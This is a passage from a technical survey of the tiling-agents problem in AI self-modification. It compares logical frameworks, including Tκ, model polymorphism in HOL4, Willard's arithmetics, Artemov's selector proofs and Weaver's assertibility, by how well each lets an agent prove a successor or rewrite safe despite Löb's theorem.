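Some goals with graded payoffs also have the Π₁ form. The agent that Fallenstein and Soares describe has a fallback action and an untrusted component, the suggester, which proposes another action together with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high. The agent checks the proof and takes the proposed action if the proof is correct. If utility is a sum of rewards over an infinite future, and later rewards count for less and less so that the total weight is finite, the agent can calculate the most reward that could still come after any time t. The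 new action is then at least as good as the fallback if and only if, for all times t and t′, the new action's rewards up to t, plus the most that could still follow, are at least the fallback's rewards up to t′. Each instance is a finite calculation, provided that the rewards and weights are computable fractions. The sound sequence therefore lets such an agent approve rewrites indefinitely for graded payoffs as well as for goals that are simply met or not. Fallenstein and Soares give the reduction but leave out the details of the full proof.

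### Fallenstein's Tκ

Both repaired sequences contain infinitely many theories. Another of Fallenstein's constructions, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call parametric polymorphism, uses only one. Add to the language of PA a new symbol κ, which stands for some whole number that the axioms do not specify. The theory Tκ consists of the axioms of PA and, for every formula φ, the axiom

κ > 0 → for all x, (□φ(x, κ) → φ(x, κ − 1)),

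where □ means provability in Tκ itself. In words, if Tκ proves something about κ, and κ isn't 0, then the same thing is true of κ − 1.

When φ is the falsehood 0 = 1, κ doesn't occur in it, so the replacement changes nothing. Tκ therefore proves "if κ > 0, then Tκ is consistent". By Gödel's theorem, a consistent Tκ then cannot prove that κ > 0, but this limitation is harmless.

The proof that Tκ is sound goes by induction on the number k that κ stands for.

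- If k = 0, the condition κ > 0 fails, so all the trust axioms hold trivially. The axioms of PA hold as always.
- Suppose that all the axioms are true when κ stands for k. Then so are all the theorems. Now let κ stand for k + 1. The trust axiom says that if Tκ proves φ(x, κ), then φ(x, k) is true, and this holds because theorems are true when κ stands for k.

So every theorem of Tκ is true no matter which ordinary whole number (0, 1, 2 and so on) κ stands for. The theory works like a plain stack of unspecified height.

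An agent that uses Tκ has to prove that an act is "safe for κ steps", meaning that if the agent performs it now, nothing bad happens in the next κ steps. Suppose a parent wants to build a successor that follows the same rule in the same theory. If κ = 0, there are no steps in which anything could go wrong. If κ > 0, the first step is the building itself, which the parent can check directly. The successor then performs some act that it has proved safe for κ steps, and by the trust axiom that act is safe for κ − 1 steps. Together with the first step, this makes κ steps, so the parent has proved what the rule requires. The parent did not need to know which act the successor would choose, and the successor can approve another agent by the same argument.

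Parent and successor use a theory with exactly the same axioms, so Tκ literally keeps the same-theory assumption. But when a successor proves a claim about κ, the parent infers a claim about κ − 1 instead.

A person who accepts the induction can conclude that the chain of agents is safe for every number of steps, and therefore forever, but the agents can conclude only that it is safe for κ steps. If an agent learns that Tκ proves an act safe for κ steps, the trust axiom lets it conclude that the act is safe for κ − 1 steps, but it still has no proof covering every number of steps at once.

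The method also requires a goal that nobody can violate in zero steps. If the goal is a fixed sentence G, as in the register example, the trust axiom lets the parent conclude only "if κ > 0, the successor's acts achieve G", and the parent cannot prove that κ > 0. If the designer lets agents act on proofs of this conditional, a parent trusting a successor's proof of it can conclude only "if κ > 1, the act achieves G", and the bound on κ rises by one with each generation. To avoid this, the designer would have to restate the goal as "no wrong pair is written within κ steps", so Tκ changes the goal assumption as well.

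Finally, Tκ proves nothing that PA does not about sentences that don't mention κ, because reading κ as 0 makes every trust axiom trivial. A designer could make the parent stronger by adding the assumption κ > 7, which implies among other things that Tκ is consistent. The parent can then trust a successor that assumes κ > 6, but not one that assumes κ > 7, because it can accept the successor's theorems only with κ replaced by κ − 1. The extra strength therefore shrinks with each successor until only plain Tκ is left.

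### Reflection in a theorem prover

Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar wanted to know whether such reasoning could run on a real proof checker. MIRI's 2015 announcement of their results, *New paper*, explains that researchers had done little hands-on work on modelling a verification system inside itself, and that theory alone might leave them with a poor sense of where the engineering would be hard.

They worked in HOL4, one of a family of theorem provers based on higher-order logic (HOL). In these programs, a user builds formal proofs while the machine checks every step. Kumar and others had already described HOL inside HOL4. The user works in outer HOL, and inner HOL is a mathematical object that outer HOL describes. They had also shown that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model, that is, under every interpretation of its symbols that satisfies the axioms. But truth in a model is a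 fact about sets that stand in for numbers, functions and so on. A user who wants to know whether an ordinary statement holds still needs a way to get from truth in a model to the statement itself.

Fallenstein and Kumar's software takes a statement in outer HOL, writes its inner copy and constructs a model in which each symbol of the copy matches its outer counterpart. It then produces a machine-checked theorem that the copy is true in this model exactly when the original statement holds. Together with the earlier result, this theorem implies that if inner HOL proves the copy, the statement holds. The software can do this for any statement, true or false, that does not mention the universe of sets used to build the model. The code is about 1,800 lines long, with about 1,000 more lines of supporting proofs. The most important difficulty they had not expected from the theory came from HOL's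 polymorphism, which lets one symbol apply to objects of many types.

Gödel's theorem means that HOL cannot provide this without an extra assumption. Fallenstein and Kumar assume a strongly inaccessible cardinal, which is an uncountable size that one cannot reach by collecting all the subsets of a smaller set or by combining fewer than that many smaller sets. They use this cardinal to obtain a model of set theory, and use that model to obtain a model of inner HOL. The assumption is common in set theory, but stronger than a model of HOL requires.

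With one inaccessible cardinal, outer HOL can trust inner HOL once, but only for proofs that don't assume the cardinal exists. If those proofs assume one inaccessible, outer HOL must assume two, one larger than the other. In general, outer HOL needs n + 1 nested inaccessibles to trust proofs that use n. This is the same structure as the plain stack, with cardinals as the levels.

To get past the stack, Fallenstein and Kumar leave the number of cardinals open, much as Tκ leaves κ open. Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version. Safe(t, v) means that version v and any updates it permits behave safely for t updates. LCA(t) means that there are t nested inaccessible cardinals. The system installs v only with a proof in inner HOL that, for all t, LCA(t) implies Safe(t, v).

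From such a proof, the software derives that for all t, LCA(t + 1) implies Safe(t, v), which takes one cardinal more than the proof assumed. But the first system is safe for t + 1 updates if it behaves safely until its first update and every version it installs is then safe for t more. So LCA(t + 1) implies that the first system is safe for t + 1 updates, and the number of cardinals again matches the number of updates. An updated version can use the same reasoning to justify its own replacement mechanism, even if it differs from the first system's. Fallenstein and Kumar call the technique model polymorphism, because the proof may use a different model of inner HOL for each t.

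Anyone who wants the unconditional conclusion must still believe LCA(t) for every t. ZFC plus the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, an inaccessible cardinal κ with κ inaccessibles below it, proves that this can be satisfied. Assuming a Mahlo cardinal exists is much stronger than assuming a single inaccessible does, although it is not uncommon in set theory.

A designer who is willing to keep the replacement mechanism fixed needs far less. The system could require a proof that the new version is safe until its next replacement, and check that the new version either has the same mechanism and proof checker or has neither. The designer then has to show only once that the checker and its logic are reliable. Amin argues more generally for requiring self-modifications to carry proofs in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, citing progress in verification and large language models.

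Other theorem provers involve different trade-offs. Nuprl's designers gave it a rule for going from "φ is provable" to φ, but each use has a level and may rely only on proofs from lower levels, as in the plain stack. Milawa lets a user replace its entire proof checker, given a proof that the old checker could already prove everything the new one accepts. This condition doesn't mention truth, but it prevents the new checker from proving anything the old logic can't. Fallenstein and Kumar suggested an extensible version of HOL that would instead require the new checker's theorems to be true, but left it for future work.

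They had also planned toy agents that would reason with model polymorphism. By 2019 this work was partly done. *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (Creighton, 2019) reports that Kumar and his team tried to implement the approach in a toy setting called Botworld. Proving a theorem about several steps of self-reflection turned out to be a "massive undertaking". Kumar said the team had built much of the infrastructure and had a better idea of what a proof and a prototype agent would take.

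### The routes on the four tests

| Route | Indefinite tiling | Coherent quantified belief | Reflective trust | Naturalistic trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain stack | No | Only for proofs in lower theories | Not in its own theory | Only towards lower theories |
| Herreshoff's guarded sequence | Yes, with a false belief about ZF | Only for proofs in later theories | Not in its own theory | Only towards later theories |
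| Fallenstein's sound sequence | Yes, for Π₁ goals | Only for Π₁ claims proved in later theories | Not in its own theory | Only for Π₁ claims, towards later theories |
| Tκ | Yes, for goals stated over κ steps | Only if κ > 0 | No, each use costs a step | In part, one step short |
| Model polymorphism in HOL | Yes, for safety over t updates, given large cardinals | Only with an extra cardinal | No, each use costs a cardinal | In part, one cardinal short |

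No route fully passes the second test, as we would expect from Weaver's proof. The stack and the two sequences offer a substitute. If an agent in T₀ proves that T₁ proves A(n) for every n, it can conclude that A(n) holds for every n. In the sound sequence, this works only when A(n) is a Π₁ sentence.

The same substitute makes the failure on reflective trust less serious. If an agent in T₀ finds a short proof that T₁ proves A, it may accept A without writing out the long proof, though in the sound sequence this again applies only to Π₁ sentences. The agent could therefore do most of its work in T₁ and use T₀ only to approve the results. How much an agent loses without reflective trust is also uncertain. Fallenstein and Kumar cite John Harrison's 1995 survey of theorem provers that use reflection to shorten proofs, which found no evidence that reflection had ever made an otherwise infeasible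 technique feasible, though it sometimes brought a significant speed-up. A library for this kind of reflection was later instrumental in formally verifying the four-colour theorem.

Naturalistic trust works worst in the two sequences, because whether one agent can trust another depends on their indices. If agents in T₃ and T₅ meet, the T₃ agent can build up trust in the T₅ agent through T₄, but not the other way round, and two agents in T₃ cannot trust each other at all. Under Tκ all agents are in the same position. If one agent tells another that an act is safe for κ steps, the listener can conclude that it is safe for κ − 1 steps. The listener can therefore let the other agent perform the act one step later, but cannot perform it now itself.

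## Systems said to verify their own soundness

The approaches so far either give the successor a different theory or change a number each time one agent relies on another's proof. Neither would be necessary if one consistent system could verify its own soundness, and several logicians claim to have such systems. Their claims need not contradict Gödel's or Löb's theorem, because both theorems apply only under certain conditions. To judge a claim, a designer can ask what the system proves, which of the theorems' conditions it doesn't meet, and whether a parent could use the result to approve a successor.

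### A test that uses one derivability condition

A system can avoid Gödel's second theorem and still be useless to a parent. Let K be the sentence a → G, and consider again the successor whose only possible act, a, is to write 1 and 1, and which acts exactly when T proves K. Because the pair is wrong, T proves that K is equivalent to its own unprovability (T ⊢ K ↔ ¬□K). Now suppose the parent has the conditional it needs.

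1. T ⊢ □K → K. This is the supposition.
2. T ⊢ □K → ¬□K. From line 1 and the equivalence.
3. T ⊢ ¬□K. From line 2.
4. T ⊢ K. From line 3 and the equivalence.
5. T ⊢ □K. The first derivability condition, applied to line 4.

Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other. Löb's theorem uses all three derivability conditions, but this argument uses only the first. It also works if □ is replaced by any predicate that meets the first condition, provided that the successor acts exactly when that predicate holds of a → G. So a system that fails only the second or third condition may prove its own consistency, but it cannot prove the whole soundness schema.

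Consistency alone can still be useful. It was enough for Π₁ goals in Fallenstein's sound sequence, because the successor's theory could refute any false Π₁ sentence it proved, and the two proofs together would give a proof of 0 = 1. A self-verifying system helps a parent in this way only if refuting the false sentence and combining the two proofs both still work inside it.

### Willard's arithmetics

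From 1993 on, Dan Willard published a series of arithmetics that prove their own consistency. In *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program* (2018), Willard calls a system self-justifying if one of its axioms or theorems states that the system is consistent and the system is in fact consistent.

The first requirement is easy to meet. Using self-reference, a designer can add an axiom stating that no proof of 0 = 1 exists from the other axioms together with this one. But as Willard recalls, Kleene, Rogers and Jeroslow all warned that the new axiom may make the system inconsistent. Adding it to PA does this, because the result contains PA and proves its own consistency. Willard found arithmetics weak enough to remain consistent when the axiom is added.

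*A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011), an earlier paper in the series, describes the method as an "axiomatic declaration of self-consistency". The proof of consistency inside the system is therefore a single line citing an axiom. This proof gives someone who doubts the system no reason to trust it. That reason has to come from Willard's own proof, which he carries out in a stronger theory.

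These arithmetics are weak because they prove fewer operations total than PA does. An operation is total if it gives a result for all inputs, and PA proves this of x + 1, x + y and x × y. Which of these a system can prove total while also verifying its own consistency depends on its method of deduction. Hilbert-style deduction includes modus ponens, the step from "φ" and "if φ then ψ" to "ψ". Semantic tableaux lack this rule and prove a sentence by breaking its negation into parts until every branch contains a contradiction. Some of Willard's systems prove addition total and verify their consistency under tableaux. Others verify it under Hilbert-style deduction but cannot prove even that x + 1 always exists.

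These limits cannot be relaxed. Combined work by Pudlák, Solovay, Nelson, Wilkie and Paris shows that no natural system that proves that x + 1 is a total function can verify its own consistency under Hilbert-style deduction. Willard, extending a method of Adamowicz and Zbierski, showed that a natural system that proves multiplication is total cannot verify its own consistency even under tableau deduction.

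Multiplication matters because it makes numbers grow fast. Squaring 2 a hundred times gives 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰, whereas doubling would take about 2¹⁰⁰ steps to reach it. Willard concedes that his systems have no short proof that such numbers exist, but argues that practical problems, such as global warming, do not require one. His systems can still prove versions of all the Π₁ theorems of PA. They can also check particular products by expressing them through division. With rounding down, 2 × 6 = 12 holds because 12 / 2 is 6 and 11 / 2 is less than 6. So a successor that used such a system could work on the register puzzle.

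The parent, using the same system, has the sentence "there is no proof of 0 = 1", but it needs □(a → G) → (a → G), where a stands for writing 1 and 1. Suppose the successor writes this pair, having proved a → G, and suppose the system can prove a and refute G by calculation. The parent must then use the second derivability condition to combine the three proofs into a proof of 0 = 1. Tableaux lack modus ponens, so they cannot combine the proofs directly. A standard procedure can rebuild the combination as a single tableau, but the new proof may be so much longer that the system cannot prove it exists. In the systems that do have modus ponens, the combined proof has a larger number than its parts, but those systems cannot prove that there is always a larger number.

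So the parent was relying on the condition that fails. A designer could try a stronger axiom stating that no such set of three proofs exists, but that axiom would need its own consistency proof from outside the system. And if the system meets the first derivability condition, the five-line argument still rules out the full schema.

### Consistency statements that PA does prove

Gödel's second theorem depends on how a sentence expresses consistency as well as on how strong the theory is. *Theorems of Tarski's Undefinability and Godel's Second Incompleteness* (2015) accordingly states only that, for a strong enough theory, there exists an unprovable sentence that expresses its consistency "in a way or another". Other sentences may express it differently, and PA proves some of them.

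J. Barkley Rosser's 1936 proof predicate is one source of such sentences. A proof of φ counts as a Rosser proof if no proof of ¬φ has a smaller number. If PA is consistent, every proof in PA is a Rosser proof, so the sentences with Rosser proofs are exactly the theorems of PA. But PA can prove that 0 = 1 has no Rosser proof. Let m be the number of a proof of 0 ≠ 1 in PA. PA can prove, case by case, that no number below m is a proof of 0 = 1. Any proof of 0 = 1 with a number above m would not count, because the proof of 0 ≠ 1 has a smaller number.

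This argument does not rule out a proof of 0 = 1 with a number above m, and few logicians accept the sentence as a statement of consistency. Even Artemov, a critic of the usual reading of Gödel's theorem, attributes the sentence's provability to a syntactic trick (*Provability of Consistency*, 2026). The Rosser predicate meets the first derivability condition, so it must fail the second or the third. The second could fail if φ → ψ and φ both have Rosser proofs, but the proof of ψ built from them, which has a larger number than either, comes after a proof of ¬ψ.

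A programmer could build a successor that acts on Rosser proofs, since the extra check is finite. Suppose that before writing 1 and 1 it must find a Rosser proof of the arithmetical sentence "1 + 1 = 8 and 1 × 1 = 12". PA refutes this sentence and can check that no number smaller than the one coding the refutation codes a proof of it. The parent can therefore prove that the successor will never write 1 and 1, which it could not do with ordinary proofs. But the parent first had to refute the pair itself. There are infinitely many wrong pairs, and this method handles them one at a time, whereas the no-foresight assumption requires one argument that covers them all. If the successor acts exactly when it finds a Rosser proof of a → G, the five-line argument also applies.

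In 1960, Solomon Feferman instead changed what counts as an axiom. He listed the axioms of PA in order and counted the nth axiom only if the first n are consistent. If PA is consistent, every axiom counts. PA can prove that the counted axioms are consistent, because a contradiction would use only finitely many of them. The last one used, say the nth, counts only if the first n are consistent, so the first n could not have led to the contradiction.

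PA also proves of each particular axiom that it counts, because PA proves the consistency of every finite part of itself. So Feferman's predicate meets the first condition. It meets the second because two proofs from counted axioms combine into another. Only the third condition remains, and no finite calculation can confirm in general that an axiom counts, since a contradiction could still turn up later.

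With this predicate, a parent comes close to what it needs. PA proves that no false Π₁ sentence has a proof in Feferman's sense. A false Π₁ sentence has a counterexample, which a few basic axioms are enough to verify, and PA proves that those axioms count. If the sentence also had a proof in Feferman's sense, the counted axioms would prove both it and its negation, which PA rules out. If the successor acted only on Feferman's proofs, a parent in PA could approve it for every Π₁ goal.

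Nobody can build that successor, because its proof checker would first have to decide whether each axiom used in a proof counts under Feferman's definition. A real checker accepts ordinary proofs, so to use Feferman's result, the parent would have to prove that every sentence with an ordinary proof also has one in Feferman's sense. PA cannot prove this even for the sentence 0 = 1, since it would then prove its own consistency in the ordinary sense too. The successor could perhaps accept an axiom after finding an ordinary proof that it counts, but the parent would then have to trust that ordinary proof.

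Logicians are still working out how far the derivability conditions can be weakened before a theory can prove its own consistency. *Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem* (2025) lists two such cases as open. Settling them would clarify which predicates allow a provable consistency statement, but the five-line argument would still apply to any predicate that met the first condition.

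### Artemov's series of instances

Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, keeps the standard predicate but changes what it means to prove consistency. Let C(n) be the sentence "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1". The usual consistency sentence is "for all x, C(x)". In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024), Artemov argues that Hilbert instead wanted an operation that takes any given derivation and shows it to be free of contradictions. On this view, consistency is the series C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on, with one sentence for each actual derivation. The single sentence is stronger because, in some structures that satisfy PA, it also covers extra elements that code no real proof. Artemov therefore calls it a "strengthening fallacy" to conclude from the unprovability of the single sentence that PA cannot prove itself consistent.

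Artemov proves a series with what he calls a selector proof. It consists of a computable function s, the selector, that turns each n into a proof of the nth sentence, and one proof in PA that s always succeeds. Mathematicians often argue this way without remarking on it. For example, the textbook proof of complete induction is a recipe for deriving each instance of that principle from ordinary induction. For consistency, the selector works as follows.

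1. Take a derivation D in PA, and find an n such that D uses only the first n axioms.
2. Write out PA's proof that the first n axioms are consistent.
3. Conclude that D does not prove 0 = 1.

PA can prove that this recipe works for every D. The derivability conditions all hold, and the usual consistency sentence remains unprovable. Artemov does not dispute Gödel's mathematics.

*Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) shows that, for any property F that a computer can check, a theory T has a selector proof that every number has F if and only if T proves "if T is consistent, then every number has F". For PA's own consistency, the condition becomes "if PA is consistent, then PA is consistent", which is a tautology. Gadsby does not try to settle the philosophical dispute over how much such a proof establishes.

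This result follows from the same two-case argument that Weaver used against coherent quantified belief. Artemov had already described a selector that works this way, and called its output "fake" in the case where x does code a proof of 0 = 1. He grants that the selector meets the formal definition, but denies that it proves consistency, since it would succeed even if x did contain a contradiction. The genuine selector rests on an argument that no derivation contains a contradiction.

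Someone has to judge informally which selector is genuine, and an objector may ask why a proof that is supposed to be internal to PA depends on such a judgement. Artemov replies in his 2026 paper that the orthodox view needs a similar judgement to exclude Rosser's consistency statement. This seems fair as a point about what mathematicians may claim. But a parent in PA reasons from the formal theorem "for every x, PA proves C(x)", and the fake selector also yields that theorem.

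The soundness schema also has a version in series form. For each number p and each act a, PA proves

"if p codes a proof of a → G, then a → G".

If p codes such a proof, PA can prove the same thing by the same steps. If it doesn't, PA can prove that it doesn't, and the conditional holds trivially. PA therefore proves the conditional in either case, a fact Gadsby traces to Gödel. Gadsby credits Feferman with the further fact that PA can verify this for all p and a at once. So PA proves, in Artemov's sense, that its successor's judgements are sound.

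The parent, however, needs □(a → G) → (a → G), which assumes only that some p exists, without saying which. To derive this from the series, the parent must go from "for every p, PA proves the conditional for p" to "for every p, the conditional holds". That step requires coherent quantified belief, which no consistent theory of this kind has. Once the successor produces a particular p, the parent can check it and accept the act, but then it is supervising the successor instead of delegating to it.

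Even the series fails when proofs refer to other proofs, as they will in a chain of agents. If PA proves no false claim of existence, then for each particular y it proves "if y is a proof that some proof of 0 = 1 exists, then 0 = 1". But Gadsby shows that PA cannot verify that it proves all these conditionals. Applying selectors to selectors doesn't help, because any formula that has a selector proof of a selector proof already has a plain selector proof. In 2019, Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently found that PA also has no selector proof of the consistency of the stronger theory that adds PA's consistency as an axiom.

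One fact behind Artemov's selector does help a parent. According to Gadsby, PA proves the soundness schema for each finite set of its own axioms, so a parent in PA can approve a successor that uses only the first million, say. That successor cannot prove the schema for those same million axioms, so each later agent must use fewer, until none are left. This is the plain stack again, with the first parent at its first infinite level.

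Gödel's theorem rules out any selector proof of PA's consistency whose outputs all use axioms from one finite set, because PA could turn such a proof into a proof of the usual consistency sentence. It doesn't rule out Artemov's selector, which needs more and more axioms as the derivations become more complex.

Artemov reports two related preprints from 2026. In one, Harald Grobner extends selector proofs to other theories, including the set theory ZF. In the other, Bryan Ford works in a non-classical arithmetic and adds a rule that yields a single consistency sentence but also makes the system stronger. Artemov concludes that formal systems face no logical barrier to "self-verification of their actual derivations", and that safe AI is now a matter of engineering, alignment and formal verification. A parent can verify an actual derivation, but it must approve a successor before the successor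 has produced any.

### Weaver's assertibility operator

Weaver leaves provability alone and adds a second notion, assertibility. A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, in whatever system or in none. Write ■φ for "φ is assertible". (Weaver's own symbol is the box, which here stands for provability.) His axioms are:

1. ■(A ∨ B) ↔ (■A ∨ ■B)
2. ■(A ∧ B) ↔ (■A ∧ ■B)
3. If ■A(n) for some n, then ■(for some n, A(n))
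4. ■(for all n, A(n)) ↔ for all n, ■A(n)
5. ■(A → B) → (■A → ■B)
6. A → ■A

Weaver calls the sixth axiom capture. Its converse, ■A → A, which he calls release, is not an axiom. Adopting it would mean assuming that every justification is sound, including those that use release itself, which he considers circular.

Release would also bring back the Liar paradox. Let L be equivalent to ¬■L. If L holds, then L is not assertible, but by capture it is, so the system proves ¬L. With release, ¬L would give ¬■L, which is equivalent to L, and the system would be inconsistent. Assuming that every sentence is either true or false would also make 0 = 1 assertible, so Weaver uses intuitionistic logic, which does not make that assumption for sentences containing ■.

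Add these axioms to a theory S that contains PA, along with a "jump" axiom stating that all the axioms so far are assertible. Weaver's Theorem 3.1 says that the resulting system, S■, proves

□φ → ■φ for every sentence φ,

as a single general statement, where □ means provability in S■. The proof goes through a derivation line by line. The axioms are assertible by the jump axiom, and the jump axiom by capture. Axioms 4 and 5 then show that each inference leads from assertible sentences to an assertible one.

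S■ also proves that its own consistency is assertible. By the two-case argument, it proves for every g that "g is not a proof of 0 = 1" is provable, and therefore assertible. Axiom 4 then lets it conclude that the general claim, "no g is a proof of 0 = 1", is assertible. This is compatible with Gödel's and Löb's theorems. Their conditions all hold for S■, but S■ proves that its theorems are assertible and does not prove in general that they are true.

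#### Acting on what is assertible

To make the theorem useful, Weaver changes the act-on-proof assumption. Under his box rule, whenever a sentence A licenses an act, ■A licenses it too. Since □A implies ■A, a machine can now act when it has proved only that a proof of A exists. A simpler rule would let □A itself license the act, but it would fail when the machine has proved "A, or A is provable" but not A or □A separately. Under Weaver's axioms, both A and □A imply ■A, so the machine can prove ■A from the disjunction and act.

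The seemingly even simpler approach of deleting every mention of provability from a sentence before deciding whether it licenses the act can turn a theorem into a falsehood. For example, PA proves "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1". Deleting the mentions of provability leaves "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

With the box rule, the parent can also use the assistant that Weaver would allow to prove theorems but not to act. When the assistant reports a proof of A, the parent has □A, derives ■A and acts. This still gives up the one-rule assumption. The parent has to perform every act itself, so the arrangement suits tasks where the right act is hard to find but easy to perform, as in the register example.

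The box rule is not enough when the successor itself acts. Let b be the act of building the successor. The parent can prove b → ■G, but its rule requires a proof of b → G or ■(b → G), and S■ cannot derive either from b → ■G. Weaver therefore changes the rule again. Agent 1 may perform an act if it proves that the act implies G with κ₁ copies of ■ in front. Agent 2 needs κ₂ copies, and so on, where each κ is one more than the next.

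1. Agent 2 performs an act c only if S■ proves c → ■…■G, with κ₂ copies of ■.
2. By Theorem 3.1, this implication is assertible.
3. If agent 2 performs c, then c is assertible by capture. By axiom 5, so is ■…■G.
4. That makes κ₂ + 1 copies of ■ in front of G, which is κ₁. Agent 1 may build agent 2.

Agent 1 must also be able to prove that agent 2 will take some action. By the same argument, agent 2 can build agent 3. Ordinary whole numbers cannot decrease forever, but any one proof uses only finitely many of the κs, and we can interpret those as ordinary numbers. All the agents use the same axioms, and each handover uses up a step. This is much like Tκ, except that the steps here count layers of assertibility instead of time.

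#### What a licence of this kind is worth

The pair 1 and 1 shows the difficulty with this. The parent needs □(a → G) → (a → G), but has only □(a → G) → ■(a → G). Suppose the successor, following the original rule, writes the pair. By capture and axiom 5, G is then assertible. But the parent knows by arithmetic that G is false, so ¬G is also assertible, and therefore so is 0 = 1. The parent has shown that writing the pair would make a falsehood assertible, but this is not a contradiction in S■, because the parent cannot prove that falsehoods are never assertible.

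If S is consistent, S■ cannot prove of any sentence that it is *not* assertible. This follows from Weaver's remark that any model of S becomes a model of S■ if we count every sentence as assertible. The axioms therefore allow every sentence to be assertible.

The best reply is Weaver's Theorem 3.2, which shows that if S is sound, S■ never proves a false sentence of arithmetic, either alone or with any number of ■s in front. So an agent that acts on ■A, for an arithmetical A, will not act on a falsehood, though it cannot prove this about itself. For the chain of agents, Weaver assumes that versions of both theorems hold for the language the agents use to describe their actions and goal.

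So the designer supplies, from outside the system, the guarantee that the parent lacks. The designer must believe that S is sound, because consistency is not enough. For example, the theory U, which adds to PA the false axiom that PA proves 0 = 1, is consistent but unsound. If S is U, then S■ proves that every sentence is assertible, including 0 = 1, and the box rule would permit an agent using S■ to perform any act.

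### Löb-safe logics of knowledge and belief

Ahrenbach found that the standard logics of belief become inconsistent for an agent that can form Löb's self-referential sentence. He calls a logic Löb-safe if, for each of its operators, either one of the conditions behind Löb's theorem fails or the logic lacks the principle that excludes contradictory beliefs. The two replacements he proposes keep that principle and give up the third condition, which philosophers call positive introspection. An agent may then believe φ without believing that it believes φ.

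In each logic, Kφ means that the agent knows φ, and Bφ that it believes φ. Knowledge implies belief, and whatever the agent knows is true. To make up for the loss of introspection, the first logic has an axiom of "reasonable belief": if the agent believes φ, then its knowing φ is compatible with its beliefs. The second logic has a weaker axiom, which requires only that its knowing φ be compatible with what it knows.

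The truth axiom, Kφ → φ, has just the form a parent needs. With a → G for φ, it reads

K(a → G) → (a → G).

But both logics also have the rule that the agent knows every theorem, which is the first derivability condition. Suppose the agent has a sentence M such that M ↔ ¬KM is a theorem. KM implies M by the truth axiom, and M implies ¬KM by the equivalence, so ¬KM is a theorem, and therefore so is M. KM is then a theorem too, by the rule. This is the five-line argument with K in place of □, and it doesn't use positive introspection. Both logics are therefore inconsistent for an agent with such a sentence.

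Ahrenbach supports the claim of safety with a small model in which Löb's theorem fails. In one of its two possible situations, p is false and the agent believes exactly what is true there. In that situation, a sentence equivalent to "I do not believe this sentence" would be true if and only if it was false. The model therefore cannot include this kind of sentence, which Ahrenbach insists a logic of human-like reasoners must allow.

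Ahrenbach's derivation of Löb's theorem starts from an equivalence that the agent knows. This counts against the possible defense that people entertain such sentences without knowing the equivalence as a theorem.

Removing knowledge and its truth axiom leaves a logic of belief in which the agent believes the consequences of its beliefs, believes every theorem and never believes a contradiction. Feferman's predicate has these three properties, so this logic is consistent even with self-reference. The parent then has ¬B(0 = 1), but it needed B(a → G) → (a → G). To derive the second from the first for a Π₁ goal, it would also need to know that its successor will believe the result of any finite calculation. Neither of Ahrenbach's logics includes that principle. A designer could add it, but would still have to explain how a machine arrives at such beliefs, since Feferman's predicate gets its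 consistency from a check that no machine can complete.

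## Changing the rule that says when to act

Most approaches so far change what the agents can prove. A designer could instead keep T for both parent and successor and change what an agent must prove before it acts. Weaver's box rule does this using a second notion, assertibility. The rules below need only provability in T.

### Two rules that fail

In the derivation, the parent knows that a successor that does a has a proof of a → G, but cannot get from there to a → G itself. One tempting repair is to let permission count as well. An agent may then do b if T proves that b leads to G, or if T proves that the rule allows b. Write A(b) for "the rule allows b". The permission rule is

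A(b) ↔ □(b → G) ∨ □A(b).

A appears on both sides, but the diagonal lemma guarantees that such a formula exists, just as it did for the sentence L. Löb's theorem then determines what the rule allows.

1. T ⊢ □A(b) → A(b). This is part of the definition, read from right to left.
2. T ⊢ A(b). Löb's theorem, applied to line 1.
3. Since T proves A(b), □A(b) is true, and the rule allows b.

These lines do not depend on what b is, so the rule allows the successor to write 1 and 1. The soundness of T does not prevent this, because A(b) is true. When b does not provably lead to G, A(b) is in effect a Henkin sentence, one equivalent to its own provability.

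The same thing can happen less visibly. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* (2017) describes a toy model in which someone asks a program X one of two questions. The first is whether X would like some chocolate. The second is whether X, given the source code of another program Y, accepts Y as its successor. X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate and so does every program it accepts, every program those programs accept, and so on. Otherwise X is a loser. For any given sentence, X can find out whether PA proves it.

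If X accepts only programs that PA proves to be winners, it cannot accept itself, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose instead that X says yes to chocolate and accepts Y exactly when PA proves the sentence W, "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". X now accepts itself, since W is trivial when Y is X, but it also accepts every loser. To see why, suppose PA proves W, so that X accepts Y. If Y is a winner, W is true. If Y is a loser, X is a loser too for accepting it, so W is true because X is not a winner. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □W → W. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves W for every program Y.

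A more careful rule lists levels of provability instead of referring to itself. Let □ⁿφ stand for φ with n boxes in front, so □²φ means "it is provable that φ is provable". The levels rule allows b if □ⁿ(b → G) holds for some n ≥ 1. If T is sound, this is safe, because we can remove the boxes one at a time until only b → G is left. Under this rule, an agent could also act on a short proof that a long proof exists.

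The rule still does not let a parent approve a successor that follows the same rule. By inspecting the successor's program, the parent can prove that if the successor does a, then a → G is provable at some level. But the rule requires a specific level at which it is provable that building the successor leads to G. The parent has proved only that some level exists for a → G, without identifying which one.

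To close the gap, the parent would need to prove the conditional "if φ is provable at some level, then φ". Ordinary provability is the first level, so this conditional implies □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, T can therefore prove the conditional only when T proves φ. The rule also allows no new acts when T is sound, since anything provable at a higher level is then provable at the first. It only saves the agent from having to find the longer first-level proof.

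A designer might add a clause allowing acts that provably lead to G at some unspecified level. The successor would then use the enlarged rule, and the parent would again be one step short of being able to approve it. A rule that referred to itself to cover all such extensions would be the same as the permission rule.

### A separate rule for rewrites

The split rule works because it asks for different things from two kinds of act. Outward acts, such as writing to the registers, still need a proof that they achieve G. When an agent rewrites its own program, it needs to prove only that the new program will obey the rule. With Ok(b) for "b obeys the rule":

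- If b is an outward act, Ok(b) ↔ □(b → G).
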